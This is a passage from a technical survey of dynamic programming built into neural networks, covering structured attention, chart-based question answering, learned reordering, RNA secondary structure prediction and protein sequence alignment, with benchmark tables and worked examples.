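*Structured Attention Networks* (Kim, Denton and colleagues, 2017) used DPs to compute attention weights. Ordinary attention scores each word on its own. One of the paper's layers decides whether to attend to each word, and four extra parameters score pairs of neighbouring decisions, which encourages the layer to select whole chunks. Another layer contains a parser that links each word to a single parent word, without crossing links. The DP computes the probability of every possible link, and each word receives an average of its potential parents' vectors, weighted by these probabilities.

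The parser was tested on rewriting formulas from a form with the operator first, such as (+ 1 2), to the usual form, (1 + 2). The training formulas had brackets nested two to four deep, and the test formulas went up to six. The scores measure how much of the output, on average, was correct before the first mistake.

| Network | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 (not in training) | Depth 6 (not in training) |
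|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention with a parser | 99.2% | 87.0% | 64.5% | 30.8% | 18.2% |
| Ordinary attention | 87.4% | 49.6% | 23.3% | 15.0% | 8.5% |
| No attention within the input | 7.6% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 1.5% |

The parser helped at every depth, but the score of the model using it halved at the first depth beyond those in training. The dynamic program works at any depth, so the errors more likely came from the networks that scored the links and wrote the output, both of which had learned from shallower formulas.

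The gains on real language were smaller. In translation from Japanese to English, the chunk layer helped mainly when the Japanese text had not already been divided into words. On unseparated characters, it raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 100, from 12.6 to 14.6. When a separate program had first divided the text into words, the score rose from 14.1 to 14.3, a gain Kim and colleagues considered unlikely to be statistically significant.

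On questions about short stories, a structured layer left accuracy almost unchanged (81.0% against 81.4%) but picked exactly the right sequence of supporting facts 53.7% of the time, up from 39.6%. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the parser scored 86.8% and ordinary attention 86.2%. Pretraining the parser on real parse trees lowered its score to 86.5%. In the printed example, the parser without pretraining found the right main verb but attached words like "the" in the wrong places.

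Mensch and Blondel built the chunk layer with their smoothed recurrence and tested it on French-to-English translation, training on a million sentence pairs. Ordinary attention and the entropy version both scored 27.96, and the squared-norm version scored about 27.2. As in the name-finding task, the squared norm's zero weights made the model easier to interpret, here by showing which French words it was using. The entropy version processed text at half the speed of ordinary attention, and the squared-norm version at a third.

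### A meaning for every phrase of a question

Apart from the formulas, these tests used sentences much like the training sentences. Bogin, Subramanian and colleagues (2020) tested new combinations directly in *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering*. Their model answers questions about images using a chart over the words of the question. For each span, it computes a vector and a denotation, the probability that the span refers to each object in the image. For "red cubes", the probabilities should be high for the red cubes and low for everything else.

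For every possible split of a span, a learned function combines the vectors of the two parts. The span's vector is the average of these combinations, weighted by a softmax over the splits. A learned mixture of four operations computes the span's denotation from those of its parts. The first keeps the objects of only one part, which suits "there is a" followed by "red cube". The second takes the intersection of the parts' objects, and the third takes their union. The fourth is a general network that also takes the image as input, for phrases such as "left of the red sphere". Training uses only the final answers as supervision.

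This method applies a learned step in CKY order. It passes on one averaged vector for each span instead of a separate answer for every tree, so it only approximates a sum over trees.

Bogin and colleagues first compared the chart model with a transformer on arithmetic expressions made of additions and multiplications. In one test, each of three operator positions always held the same operator in training, and the test expressions swapped all three operators. The transformer got 2.9% of these right and the chart model 98.4%. In another test, the models trained on expressions with up to 8 numbers and were tested on expressions with 10. The transformer got 10.4% right and the chart model 94.9%. Both models were almost perfect on expressions like those in training.

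The image questions came from CLEVR, a dataset of 100,000 computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, with about 865,000 questions made from 80 templates. CLOSURE uses the same vocabulary and kind of images, but its questions come from seven new templates that put CLEVR's ways of describing objects into new combinations. All the models below were trained on CLEVR.

| Model | CLEVR | CLOSURE |
|---|---|---|
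| FiLM (no program) | 97.0% | 60.1% |
| MAC (no program) | 98.5% | 72.4% |
| PG-Vector-NMN (predicts a program, then runs it with learned modules) | 98.0% | 71.3% |
| NS-VQA (predicts a program, then runs it with fixed rules) | 100% | 77.2% |
| GT-Vector-NMN (receives the correct program, even at test time) | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| Chart model | 99.1% | 96.1% |

Every model did well on CLEVR, but only the chart model and the one with the correct programs did well on CLOSURE. The chart model had some help from labelled scenes for 5,000 images, which were used to train its object detector. Its computation grows with the cube of the question's length, so Bogin and colleagues deleted common words such as "the" and "is", which cut the longest question from 43 words to 25. In a run without this deletion, the model scored 93.2% on CLOSURE's development questions.

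Adding 36 questions from each new template removed much of the chart model's advantage, raising MAC to 90.2% and the chart model to 97.4%. On questions that people had written about the same images, the chart model scored 76.2%, about the same as FiLM (75.9%) and below MAC (81.5%). Some of these questions don't fit a chart. Answering "What is the most common shape?" requires grouping the objects by shape, counting each group and comparing the counts, but no phrase in the question corresponds to those steps.

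### Learning to reorder a sentence

*Structured Reordering for Modeling Latent Alignments in Sequence Transduction* (Wang, Lapata and Titov, 2021) uses a chart for tasks whose output follows a different order from the input. The model first reorders the input, then produces the output from left to right. For example, it can turn "jump twice after walk around left thrice" into "after twice jump thrice walk around left", which is the order of the corresponding program.

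The model rearranges the words using a tree, and at each node it either keeps the two parts in order or swaps them. In the example it swaps "jump" with "twice", then that pair with "after", and then "walk around left" with "thrice". It leaves the two halves of the sentence in their original order. Trees of this kind can produce 22 of the 24 possible orders of four words.

For each span, the DP computes a table of probabilities that each word ends up in each position. It goes through every way to split the span in two and adds the tables for keeping and swapping the order of the two parts, weighted by their probabilities. One version of the model, Soft-ReMoto, passes this blended order to the next layer. The other, Hard-ReMoto, samples a single order using added noise and approximates the gradient.

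In two artificial tasks, the only difficulty was reordering. One was to move each operator in a formula after its numbers, so that 5 + 3 becomes 5 3 +. Training formulas had one to six levels of nesting, and test formulas had seven. The other was to convert commands like the one above into programs. Training commands had at most 5 words, and test commands had at least 6.

| Model | Deeper formulas | Longer commands |
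|---|---|---|
| Standard sequence-to-sequence network | 0% | 13.9% |
| Network that outputs one symbol per input word | 20.6% | 57.7% |
| The same, with a learned reordering but no tree | 8.8% | 48.2% |
| Soft-ReMoto | 86.9% | 100% |
| Hard-ReMoto | 83.3% | 100% |

All of them scored at least 99.5% on inputs like those in training.

GeoQuery, a harder test that uses real language, has 880 questions about US geography, each paired with a database query. Wang and colleagues tested on queries whose templates did not appear in training, and separately on queries longer than any in training.

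| Language of the questions | Standard network, new templates | Hard-ReMoto, new templates | Standard network, longer queries | Hard-ReMoto, longer queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 38.8% | 43.2% | 21.8% | 23.2% |
| Chinese | 25.4% | 45.7% | 19.8% | 22.3% |
| German | 18.8% | 22.3% | 15.2% | 16.6% |

Only the gain on new templates in Chinese is large. Two grammar-based systems that started from a pretrained language model did better in English, with 65.9% on new templates (counting any query that returned the right answer as correct) and 35.0% on longer queries. In translation from English to Japanese, Hard-ReMoto raised the BLEU score on longer sentences from 25.3 to 28.7, but it also raised the score on sentences of familiar length by 1.8 points.

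### Was it the recurrence?

The chart models combine a recurrence with a restriction on information, since a phrase's meaning can depend only on the words in it. Bogin and colleagues tested the restriction by weakening it while keeping the chart. When each word's vector could draw on the whole question, accuracy on CLOSURE's development questions fell from 96.1% to 87.5%, though this varied widely between runs. When a sequential network computed each span's vector from its words, instead of the model combining the vectors of the span's parts, accuracy fell to 83.5%. The weakened models still scored at least 97.7% on CLEVR, so an ordinary test would hardly have shown the difference.

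These scores are still above MAC's 72.4%, so the restriction on vectors accounts for only part of the gain. Some of the rest comes from the operations that Bogin and colleagues chose by hand. The chart model scored 83.8% with only the general visual operation.

The reordering experiments show more clearly that, on formulas, the model needed both the recurrence and separate word vectors for choosing the order and producing the output. Wang and colleagues normally kept these vectors separate. When the two parts shared them, accuracy on deeper formulas fell from 86.9% to 40.9% with the same recurrence. Without the tree, it was 8.8%. On the longer commands, sharing the vectors did no harm.

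Restricting a model can also help without any recurrence. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) measures how closely a transformer's vector for a phrase can be predicted from the vectors of its parts. In experiments with noisy artificial commands, this measure explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on new combinations. Training the transformer to keep the relationship between these vectors simple improved that accuracy.

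Interpreting a phrase from only its own words also causes problems when the meaning depends on earlier text. In "there is a red sphere; what is its material?", the word "its" refers to the sphere in the first clause. Bogin and colleagues had to add a separate mechanism that lets words in a second sentence refer back to the first.

### Pretrained models and newer parsers

Large pretrained models have since beaten some of these results without a parser. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on four tests of new combinations, first on correct outputs and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded the output as a whole. On GeoQuery's new templates in English, the best Qwen model scored 77.9% and the best Llama model 52.5%, compared with Hard-ReMoto's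 43.2%. GeoQuery has been public for decades, so the models may have seen parts of it in pretraining.

Longer outputs remained difficult. Wang and colleagues took their commands from SCAN, a dataset whose original length test requires longer sequences of actions than those in training. The best model in Fu and Liu's study solved 23.4% of that test. Hard-ReMoto's 100% is not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues split the data by command length and had the model output short programs. Fu and Liu found that models trained only on correct outputs often made mistakes by reproducing structures from the training data. Hard-ReMoto and Fu and Liu's best model both date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

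A newer approach to answering questions about images combines a pretrained vision-language model with programs. *NePTune* (2025) describes such a system, which answered 92.65% of CLEVR questions correctly without training on the dataset. ViperGPT, an earlier system that also writes programs, answered 36.05% correctly. The chart model scored higher than both, at 99.1%, but it trained on CLEVR. NePTune's result is for CLEVR's ordinary questions, not CLOSURE's new templates.

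Work on built-in parsing has continued on a smaller scale. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) attaches a differentiable stack to recurrent networks and transformers. A stack is a memory that returns the most recent item first, which suits nested phrases. The network learns when to add and remove items without training on parse trees.

*Neuro-symbolic Syntactic Parsing* (Zanzotto, Ranaldi and Satta, 2026) builds the original, grammar-based CKY algorithm into a network called CYKNN. The algorithm fills a table in which each entry lists the grammatical symbols that can cover one span of a string. For example, if a rule allows an S to consist of a D followed by an E, and the table has a D over the second letter and an E over the third, the algorithm adds an S over both.

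CYKNN stores the whole table as one matrix. It represents each entry, such as "D from gap 1 to gap 2", as a product of matrices for the start, the symbol and the end. The rules use approximate inverses of these matrices, so multiplying the table by the rules and then by the table again cancels the matching pieces and leaves the new entries. This multiplication applies every rule to every pair of neighbouring spans at once. Because the inverses are approximate, each round adds noise, and the network has to strengthen and clean up the symbols as it goes.

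On four versions of a very simple grammar, CYKNN outperformed both language models with more than 20 billion parameters that learned from examples in the prompt and smaller Qwen models fine-tuned for the task. Such a small grammar is a weak test of whether the approach would work on natural language. An ordinary CKY program given the grammar would parse every string correctly and without noise.

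## RNA folding

A recurrence much like the one used in chart parsing can also predict how an RNA molecule folds. Chemists have measured many of the scores it uses, so researchers can compare learned scores with the measured ones.

RNA is a chain of four kinds of building block, called bases and written A, C, G and U. It is often a single strand that folds back on itself, so bases far apart in the chain pair up. G pairs with C, A with U and, more weakly, G with U. The list of pairs is the molecule's secondary structure, which strongly affects its function. Finding this structure in the laboratory is slow and expensive. Sacco, Bussi and Sanguinetti (2026) note in *Machine Learning for RNA Secondary Structure Prediction* that, of the millions of known non-coding RNAs (those that do not carry instructions for making proteins), fewer than 0.01% have an experimentally confirmed structure.

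### Counting pairs

The simplest approach is to find the fold with the most base pairs. Ruth Nussinov and colleagues published a dynamic programming algorithm for this in 1978, and *Differentiable RNA Secondary Structure Extraction for Deep Learning* (Illman, Szikszai and colleagues, 2026) gives a modern version. Each base can have at most one partner, pairs may not cross, and at least three bases must lie between partners because the chain cannot bend more sharply.

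Let S(i, j) be the largest number of pairs in the stretch from base i to base j. Base i either stays unpaired or pairs with some base k. Pairing it with k splits the rest of the stretch into the bases between i and k and the bases after k. So

S(i, j) is the larger of S(i + 1, j) and the maximum of 1 + S(i + 1, k − 1) + S(k + 1, j) over all allowed partners k of i.

An example is the sequence GGAAAUCC, with its bases numbered 1 to 8. The only U is too close to the three As to pair with any of them, so every pair must involve one of the two Gs.

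| Stretch | First base unpaired | First base paired | Most pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–6 (GAAAU) | 0 | with 6: 1 | 1 |
| 2–7 (GAAAUC) | 0 | with 6: 1; with 7: 1 | 1 |
| 2–8 (GAAAUCC) | 0 | with 6: 1; with 7: 1; with 8: 1 | 1 |
| 1–8 (whole sequence) | 1 | with 6: 1; with 7: 1 + 1 = 2; with 8: 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |

Three folds tie for the most pairs, with two each. Base 1 can pair with 8 and base 2 with 7, or base 1 with 8 and base 2 with 6, or base 1 with 7 and base 2 with 6.

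### Measured energies and missing folds

Practical programs such as RNAstructure and RNAfold (part of the ViennaRNA package) look for the most stable fold, the one with the lowest free energy. They use the Turner model, which divides a fold into small pieces, such as two stacked pairs or the loop at the end of a stem, and adds up an energy for each piece. Chemists obtained these energies mostly by melting short synthetic RNAs. A longer recurrence, which Michael Zuker and Patrick Stiegler published in 1981, finds the lowest total, and its running time grows with the cube of the sequence length.

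The energies break the tie in the example. Pairing 1 with 8 and 2 with 7 stacks two strong G–C pairs directly on each other. Each of the other folds includes a weaker G–U pair, and one also leaves a base bulging out of the stem.

The recurrence cannot represent pairs that cross, which biologists call pseudoknots. In the example, 1 with 7 and 2 with 8 would cross, because base 2 lies inside the first pair and base 8 lies outside it. The recurrence solves the inside and the outside of each pair separately, and a crossing pair would link them. Finding the lowest-energy fold with unrestricted pseudoknots is NP-hard under most energy models, so no known method is fast in every case. Illman and colleagues estimate that pseudoknots make up about 1.4% of base pairs, though Sacco and colleagues say that roughly 40% of RNAs contain one.

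### Adding a network's scores to the energies

*RNA secondary structure prediction using deep learning with thermodynamic integration* (Sato, Akiyama and Sakakibara, 2021) describes MXfold2, which combines the measured Turner energies with a neural network. For every pair of positions, the network outputs four scores: for stacking one pair on the next, for each of the two ends of a stem, and for leaving a stretch unpaired. The program adds these scores to the Turner energies, with the sign of the energies reversed so that higher is better. A fixed Zuker-style DP then picks the fold with the highest total, so training changes only the network.

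The main part of the training loss is the highest total of any fold minus the total of the known fold. This is the earlier loss from correct paths, without smoothing. During training, the DP also adds 0.5 to a fold's total for every pair it misses and 0.005 for every false pair, so the known fold has to score higher than the others by a margin.

Sato and colleagues add a penalty for departing from the measured energies. A fold's total score is its Turner score plus the network's contribution, and the penalty is 0.125 times the square of the network's contribution to the known fold's score. If the network adds 2 to that score, the penalty is 0.5, and if it adds 8, the penalty is 8.

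The penalty on large corrections to the measured energies is meant to reduce overfitting. The network has about 800,000 parameters, and many different sets of scores rank the known folds first on the training data, including some that would be badly wrong for an unfamiliar RNA. The measured energies should apply to any family, because every RNA folds under the same physical laws. The penalty covers only the training RNAs, so it makes large corrections on a new family less likely but cannot rule them out.

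In a test on RNAs with measured energies, the model predicted folds almost as well without the penalty as with it, but its scores correlated much less with the energies. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted pairs that are right with the share of true pairs found, was 0.973 without the penalty and 0.980 with it. The rank correlation between its scores and the measured energies was 0.538 without the penalty and 0.833 with it, compared with 0.909 for RNAfold.

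### Familiar and unfamiliar families

RNAs in the same family usually fold similarly, even when their sequences differ. A sequence-wise test removes near-duplicate sequences but allows the same families in training and testing. A family-wise test keeps whole families out of training. Sato and colleagues trained four versions of their model on one dataset and evaluated them with both tests.

| Version | F1, similar structures | F1, dissimilar structures |
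|---|---|---|
| Network scores only | 0.804 | 0.494 |
| With energies added | 0.808 | 0.527 |
| With drift penalty | 0.776 | 0.583 |
| With both | 0.761 | 0.601 |

All four versions used the same DP, and the first still lost more than a third of its score. Pseudoknots cannot have caused the loss, because Sato and colleagues had removed RNAs containing them from these datasets. The restraints lowered the score by about 0.04 on familiar structures and raised it by about 0.11 on unfamiliar ones.

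The MXfold2 paper also compares the program with others on a larger dataset. ContextFold and TORNADO learn their scores and then fold with DP. SPOT-RNA uses a neural network to predict each possible base pair directly, without a folding recurrence.

| Program | F1, sequence-wise test | F1, new families |
|---|---|---|
| MXfold2 | 0.575 | 0.632 |
| SPOT-RNA | 0.597 | 0.596 |
| TORNADO | 0.561 | 0.620 |
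| ContextFold | 0.575 | 0.554 |
| RNAfold (no learning) | 0.508 | 0.617 |

The new families were easier for RNAfold, so scores can be compared fairly only within a column. MXfold2's lead over RNAfold shrank from 0.067 on the sequence-wise test to 0.015 on new families.

E2Efold did far worse than MXfold2 on new families, with an F1 of 0.036 against 0.628 when both were trained on the same data. Its network scores possible pairs, and built-in optimisation steps push the result to obey rules such as one partner per base, which can make a fold valid but don't ensure that it is correct. It has no folding recurrence and uses no measured energies. Three families made up about 90% of E2Efold's original training set, and its original test sets contained only families that were also in the training data.

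### Holding out one family at a time

Szikszai, Wise and colleagues (2022) argued in *Deep learning models for RNA secondary structure prediction (probably) do not generalize* that researchers had confused the two kinds of test in many published results. They pointed to three tRNAs, small RNAs that help to build proteins, whose sequences were less than 60% identical but whose folds looked nearly the same. Removing similar sequences from the test set can therefore leave similar structures in it.

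To show how easily a model can look good, they built a simple one. A small convolutional network predicted whether each base was paired, a formula turned its predictions into small energy adjustments, and RNAstructure's DP found the best fold. They used 3,865 RNAs of at most 512 bases from nine families. In one test, they split the RNAs at random into five parts and trained on four. In the other, they trained on eight families and tested on the ninth, rotating through all nine. They also retrained MXfold2 and UFold, which has no folding recurrence, using the family split.

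| Family | RNAstructure | Simple model, random split | Simple model, family held out | MXfold2, family held out | UFold, family held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5S ribosomal RNA | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| SRP RNA | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| tRNA | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| tmRNA | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| RNase P RNA | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
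| Group I intron | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 16S ribosomal RNA | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Telomerase RNA | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 23S ribosomal RNA | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

The simple model beat RNAstructure on average after a random split, but lost to it on every family when that family was held out of training. Both models with a built-in DP did better than UFold on average, but worse than the same kind of DP using only measured energies. MXfold2's learned scores made its predictions worse despite the drift penalty.

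The "probably" in the title is justified, because Szikszai and colleagues could retrain only two of the eight published systems they examined. The others lacked training code, did not run, needed too much memory or focused on a single family. Eight families are also very few to learn from, as they acknowledge. On the other hand, they thought MXfold2's own test on new families was too easy, because some of those families are distant relatives of families in its training data.

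### RNAs unrelated to any known family

A newer test avoids retraining on so few families. In *Deep learning for RNA secondary structure determination*, Szikszai, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 89 experimentally determined structures with no detectable relation to any family in Rfam, the main catalogue of RNA families. Many are synthetic or aptamers, short RNAs that bind a particular molecule. The researchers ran published models on these RNAs, leaving out structures that overlapped with a model's training data.

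EternaFold had the highest mean F1, at 0.758, compared with 0.742 for MXfold2 and 0.702 for SPOT-RNA. Neither EternaFold nor MXfold2 was significantly better than RNAstructure or ViennaRNA. EternaFold keeps the folding recurrence and learns new values for its energies from more than 20,000 synthetic RNAs, some of which may resemble the test structures.

MXfold2 did much better than in the 2022 test, where its average was well below RNAstructure's. It had trained on a far broader dataset this time, which may be why it matched the programs that don't use learning. But this means the network's scores added little to the measured energies on these RNAs. SPOT-RNA's mean was 0.743 before the researchers removed the structures that were in its pretraining data, so the overlap had raised its mean by about 0.04.

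Adding varied data may help more than adding data of the same kind. De Lajarte, Martin des Taillades and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse database and machine learning model to narrow the generalization gap*, used chemical probing to model the structures of 1,456 regions of human messenger RNA and 1,098 precursors of microRNAs, which are small regulatory RNAs. Probing treats an RNA with a reagent that reacts mainly with unpaired bases. They also trained eFold, a network that is based partly on AlphaFold's design and has no folding recurrence. The table compares eFold with other programs on four test sets, and the last two contain RNAs unlike most training data.

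| Program | Folding recurrence | Protein Data Bank structures | ArchiveII | Viral RNA | Long non-coding RNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNAstructure | yes | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| EternaFold | yes | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| MXfold2 | yes | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| UFold, as published | no | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| UFold, trained on eFold's data | no | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
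| eFold, before the new data | no | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| eFold, after the new data | no | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

After eFold was pretrained on more than 300,000 structures, training it on 2,554 new ones raised its score on viral RNA from 0.67 to 0.73. De Lajarte and colleagues conclude that a larger database is not enough without greater diversity. When they replaced UFold's training data, its score on ArchiveII fell from 0.85, the highest in their comparison, to 0.61, which suggests that much of the original score came from RNAs similar to those it had trained on.

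EternaFold still did best on viral RNA, and RNAstructure on long non-coding RNA. The comparison may favour these two programs because the reference structures for both test sets came from RNAstructure with probing data added, so the structures reflect its energies and its restriction to nested pairs.

### Language models without a folding recurrence

RNA language models are meant to get around the shortage of known structures by training on sequences alone. The usual method hides some of the bases and trains a transformer to predict them from the rest. A smaller network, trained on known structures, then predicts structure from the transformer's vectors.

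Penić, Vlašić and colleagues (2024), in *RiNALMo*, trained a model with 650 million parameters on 36 million sequences. On the 2022 test with one family held out, it had a mean F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.59 for RNAstructure in their run. It scored higher than RNAstructure on eight of the nine families, including tRNA (0.93 against 0.70), but scored only 0.12 on telomerase RNA, against 0.50 for RNAstructure. Penić and colleagues could not explain the low telomerase score, although telomerase RNAs are the longest in the dataset.

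Yet in the 2026 test on RNAs outside all known families, RiNALMo's mean was 0.544, significantly worse than every other program. The difference may arise partly because RiNALMo was pretrained on large public sequence collections, including Rfam. When Penić and colleagues held out a family's structures, the model had probably still trained on sequences from that family, an advantage it lacks for RNAs with no known relatives.

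But pretraining cannot be the whole explanation. RNA-FM, an earlier and smaller language model, scored 0.30 in Penić and colleagues' test and 0.710 in the 2026 one, the reverse of RiNALMo's pattern. The networks that turned the vectors into structures were also trained on different data in the two tests. One average on one benchmark is weak evidence of how such a model will do on another.

In a more controlled comparison, *Comprehensive benchmarking of large language models for RNA secondary structure prediction*, Zablocki, Bugnon and colleagues (2025) froze six language models and trained the same small network on the output of each. Two models were clearly ahead, but all six had trouble with RNAs with few relatives in the training data. *The DNA dialect*, a guide to genomic language models, says that in those cases the models could do worse than a plain encoding of the four letters. According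 to Sacco and colleagues, only ERNIE-RNA was as robust across families as energy-based programs. Its transformer has a built-in preference for bases that can pair.

Other evidence favours these models. Sacco and colleagues report that RibonanzaNet-SS, which started from a model trained to predict probing data, ranked first for secondary structure in CASP15, a contest on structures that entrants have not seen. *Scaling RNA Foundation Models through Iterative Refinement* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes Eco-RNA, which applies the same transformer layers repeatedly. Eco-RNA had the highest F1 of the models compared, with only 80 million parameters. Its predictions of hidden bases improved up to about four repetitions, with almost no difference between four and eight. A folding DP, by contrast, does more steps as the molecule gets longer.

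### Turning pair scores into a fold

SPOT-RNA, UFold and RiNALMo output a score for every pair of bases. These scores can conflict, for example when one base has high scores with two partners, so a separate step has to extract a valid fold. Illman and colleagues tested whether this step should match the way the network was trained.

Illman and colleagues trained one of their networks through a smoothed version of the pair recurrence. As in a conditional random field, the final entry is the sum of the weights of all nested folds. GGAAAUCC, for example, has ten possible folds, including the one with no pairs. If every pair scores 1, the three best folds each have probability 0.19, and bases 1 and 8 pair with probability 0.44. Training raises the probability of the known fold. Illman and colleagues limited all their networks to RNAs shorter than 200 bases to keep the sums numerically stable.

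A second network predicted each pair independently, as is usual. A third used a new normalisation, which repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of the table of pair scores and averages the table with its mirror image until each base's probabilities, including the probability of staying unpaired, sum to one. The normalisation is differentiable and allows pseudoknots, but it is not a DP.

They then extracted folds from each network in four ways: the pair recurrence, graph matching, and the quick selection rules from SPOT-RNA and RiNALMo. Graph matching finds the best set of pairs with at most one partner per base and allows pairs to cross. The table gives the mean F1.

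| Network training | Pair recurrence | Graph matching | SPOT-RNA's rule | RiNALMo's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the smoothed recurrence | 0.845 | 0.916 | 0.677 | 0.652 |
| Each pair independently | 0.848 | 0.601 | 0.871 | 0.715 |
| With the normalisation | 0.849 | 0.894 | 0.900 | 0.717 |

Graph matching did badly with independent scores because the scores were not comparable. Suppose the network scores a pair at 0.8 and scores its two bases at 0.5 and 0.4 for staying unpaired. Leaving both unpaired totals 0.9, so matching rejects the pair. After normalisation, if the pair has probability 0.8, each base has at most a 0.2 probability of staying unpaired, so matching chooses the pair.

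The network trained through the recurrence did not do best when the recurrence was also used for extraction, so using the same method in both steps does not fully explain the results. The recurrence gave almost the same F1 for all three networks. Graph matching may have done better on the first network partly because it does not require base pairs to be nested. On the outputs of the full RiNALMo model, all four methods scored between 0.863 and 0.871.

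Illman and colleagues deliberately trained and tested on the same three families. Their experiment therefore shows how extraction affects accuracy on families seen in training, and they say it does not address new ones.

### Wrong scores or missing folds

The folding DP returns the best nested fold under its scores, whatever family the RNA belongs to. If the known fold is nested and uses only allowed pairs, the DP considers it, so returning a different fold means that fold scored at least as well. The remaining errors occur because the recurrence excludes pseudoknots and unusual pairs, and returns a single fold even when a molecule switches between several or needs a protein to hold its shape.

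On average, pseudoknots are too rare to explain the large drops. If they make up 1.4% of pairs and a program predicts all the other pairs correctly, its F1 is about 0.993. They matter much more for RNAs that depend on them.

Measured energies have errors too, and the best programs based on them predict about 70% of known pairs correctly. Szikszai and colleagues (2022) added the same small energy change to every stack of pairs, but no value significantly improved predictions for all nine families. Changes between 0.04 and 0.10 kilocalories per mole raised the scores of five families and lowered those of the other four. This suggests that the energy model's errors differ between families, so correcting them for some families can make predictions for others worse.

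Probing data provide the clearest evidence that better scores help. De Lajarte and colleagues note that adding such data to RNAstructure raised its accuracy on ribosomal RNA from about 50% to 90%. The data enter as extra energy terms, and the recurrence stays the same. But probing requires a laboratory experiment on each RNA, which prediction from sequence is meant to avoid.

Researchers can also use gradients through the DP to improve the energies. Ryan Krueger and colleagues adjusted the Turner energies to make known folds more probable, as Szikszai and colleagues describe in their 2026 study. The training objective weighted each family equally and included a second term that kept the energies close to the results of melting experiments. Another group trained a folding grammar with only 21 parameters on sequences alone. The standard pairing rules emerged during training, and the grammar's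 accuracy was comparable to that of programs based on measured energies.

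## Protein sequence alignment

RNA folding programs can fall back on measured energies for an unfamiliar family, but biologists who compare proteins have no such measurements and usually take their scores from statistics on known families. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, each written as a letter. Homologs, which are proteins that descend from a common ancestor, often keep a similar shape long after mutations have changed most of their letters. An alignment pairs corresponding positions in two proteins and leaves a gap where one has gained or lost a letter.

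### Match, insert and delete

Let μ(i, j) be the score for pairing letter i of one sequence with letter j of the other, and let g be the score for a gap, which is negative. If S(i, j) is the best total for aligning the first i letters of one with the first j letters of the other, then

S(i, j) is the maximum of S(i − 1, j − 1) + μ(i, j), S(i − 1, j) + g and S(i, j − 1) + g.

The first option is a match, which pairs the two letters even if they differ. The other two are an insertion and a deletion, which leave a letter of one sequence unpaired, opposite a gap. The table aligns WKLG with WLG using scores of 2 for identical letters, −1 for different letters and −3 for a gap.

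| | start | W | L | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | −3 | −6 | −9 |
| W | −3 | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| K | −6 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| L | −9 | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| G | −12 | −7 | −2 | 3 |

The best total is 3, from pairing W, L and G with the matching letters in the other protein and leaving K unpaired. Two proteins of 300 letters each have about 10¹⁷⁹ possible alignments, but the dynamic programming table has only about 90,000 entries.

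This is the global version, which Saul Needleman and Christian Wunsch published in 1970. It must account for every letter of both sequences. The local version, which Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published in 1981, finds the best-matching stretch. It adds a fourth option, 0, which starts a new alignment, and it backtracks from the highest entry in the table until it reaches a 0. In the example it pairs only LG with LG, for a total of 4, because including the W would add 2 but the gap would subtract 3. Local alignment suits proteins that share one region and differ elsewhere.

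Classical programs take μ from a fixed table such as BLOSUM, which gives each pair of amino acids one score, regardless of where they are in the protein. *End-to-end learning of multiple sequence alignments with differentiable Smith–Waterman* (Petti, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this weakness with serine, which is small and attracts water. On the surface of a protein, evolution tends to replace serine with other amino acids that attract water. Elsewhere, only another small amino acid may fit.

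This weakness matters most for distantly related proteins. According to the review *Exploring the protein universe with distant similarity detection methods*, ordinary sequence alignment finds homologs reliably when more than 40% of their aligned letters are identical. Its accuracy drops sharply in the "twilight zone" between 20% and 35%, and below 20%, comparing the proteins' three-dimensional structures works better.

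### DeepBLAST

*Protein remote homology detection and structural alignment using deep learning* (Hamamsy, Morton and colleagues, 2023) keeps the global recurrence but replaces the fixed scores with learned ones. Its alignment system, DeepBLAST, starts from a protein language model, which learned to predict hidden amino acids just as the RNA language models learned to predict hidden bases. The language model gives each amino acid a vector, called an embedding, that depends on the amino acids around it. Trainable layers convert the embeddings into a match score and a gap score for every pair of positions, so the same two amino acids can score differently in different places.

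A recurrence with entropy smoothing then gives every pair of positions a probability of being aligned. Training compares these probabilities with an alignment from TM-align, a program that superimposes two known structures. The error signal passes back through the recurrence to the scoring layers, while the language model stays frozen. Once trained, DeepBLAST needs only the two sequences.

Unlike the usual recurrence, DeepBLAST's adds μ(i, j) at every step, including steps that open a gap. The derivative with respect to μ(i, j) is therefore the probability that the path passes through that entry, whether or not it pairs the two letters there. Petti and colleagues object that the output of an earlier implementation by Morton and colleagues cannot be read as an expected alignment because of how that implementation handles gaps.

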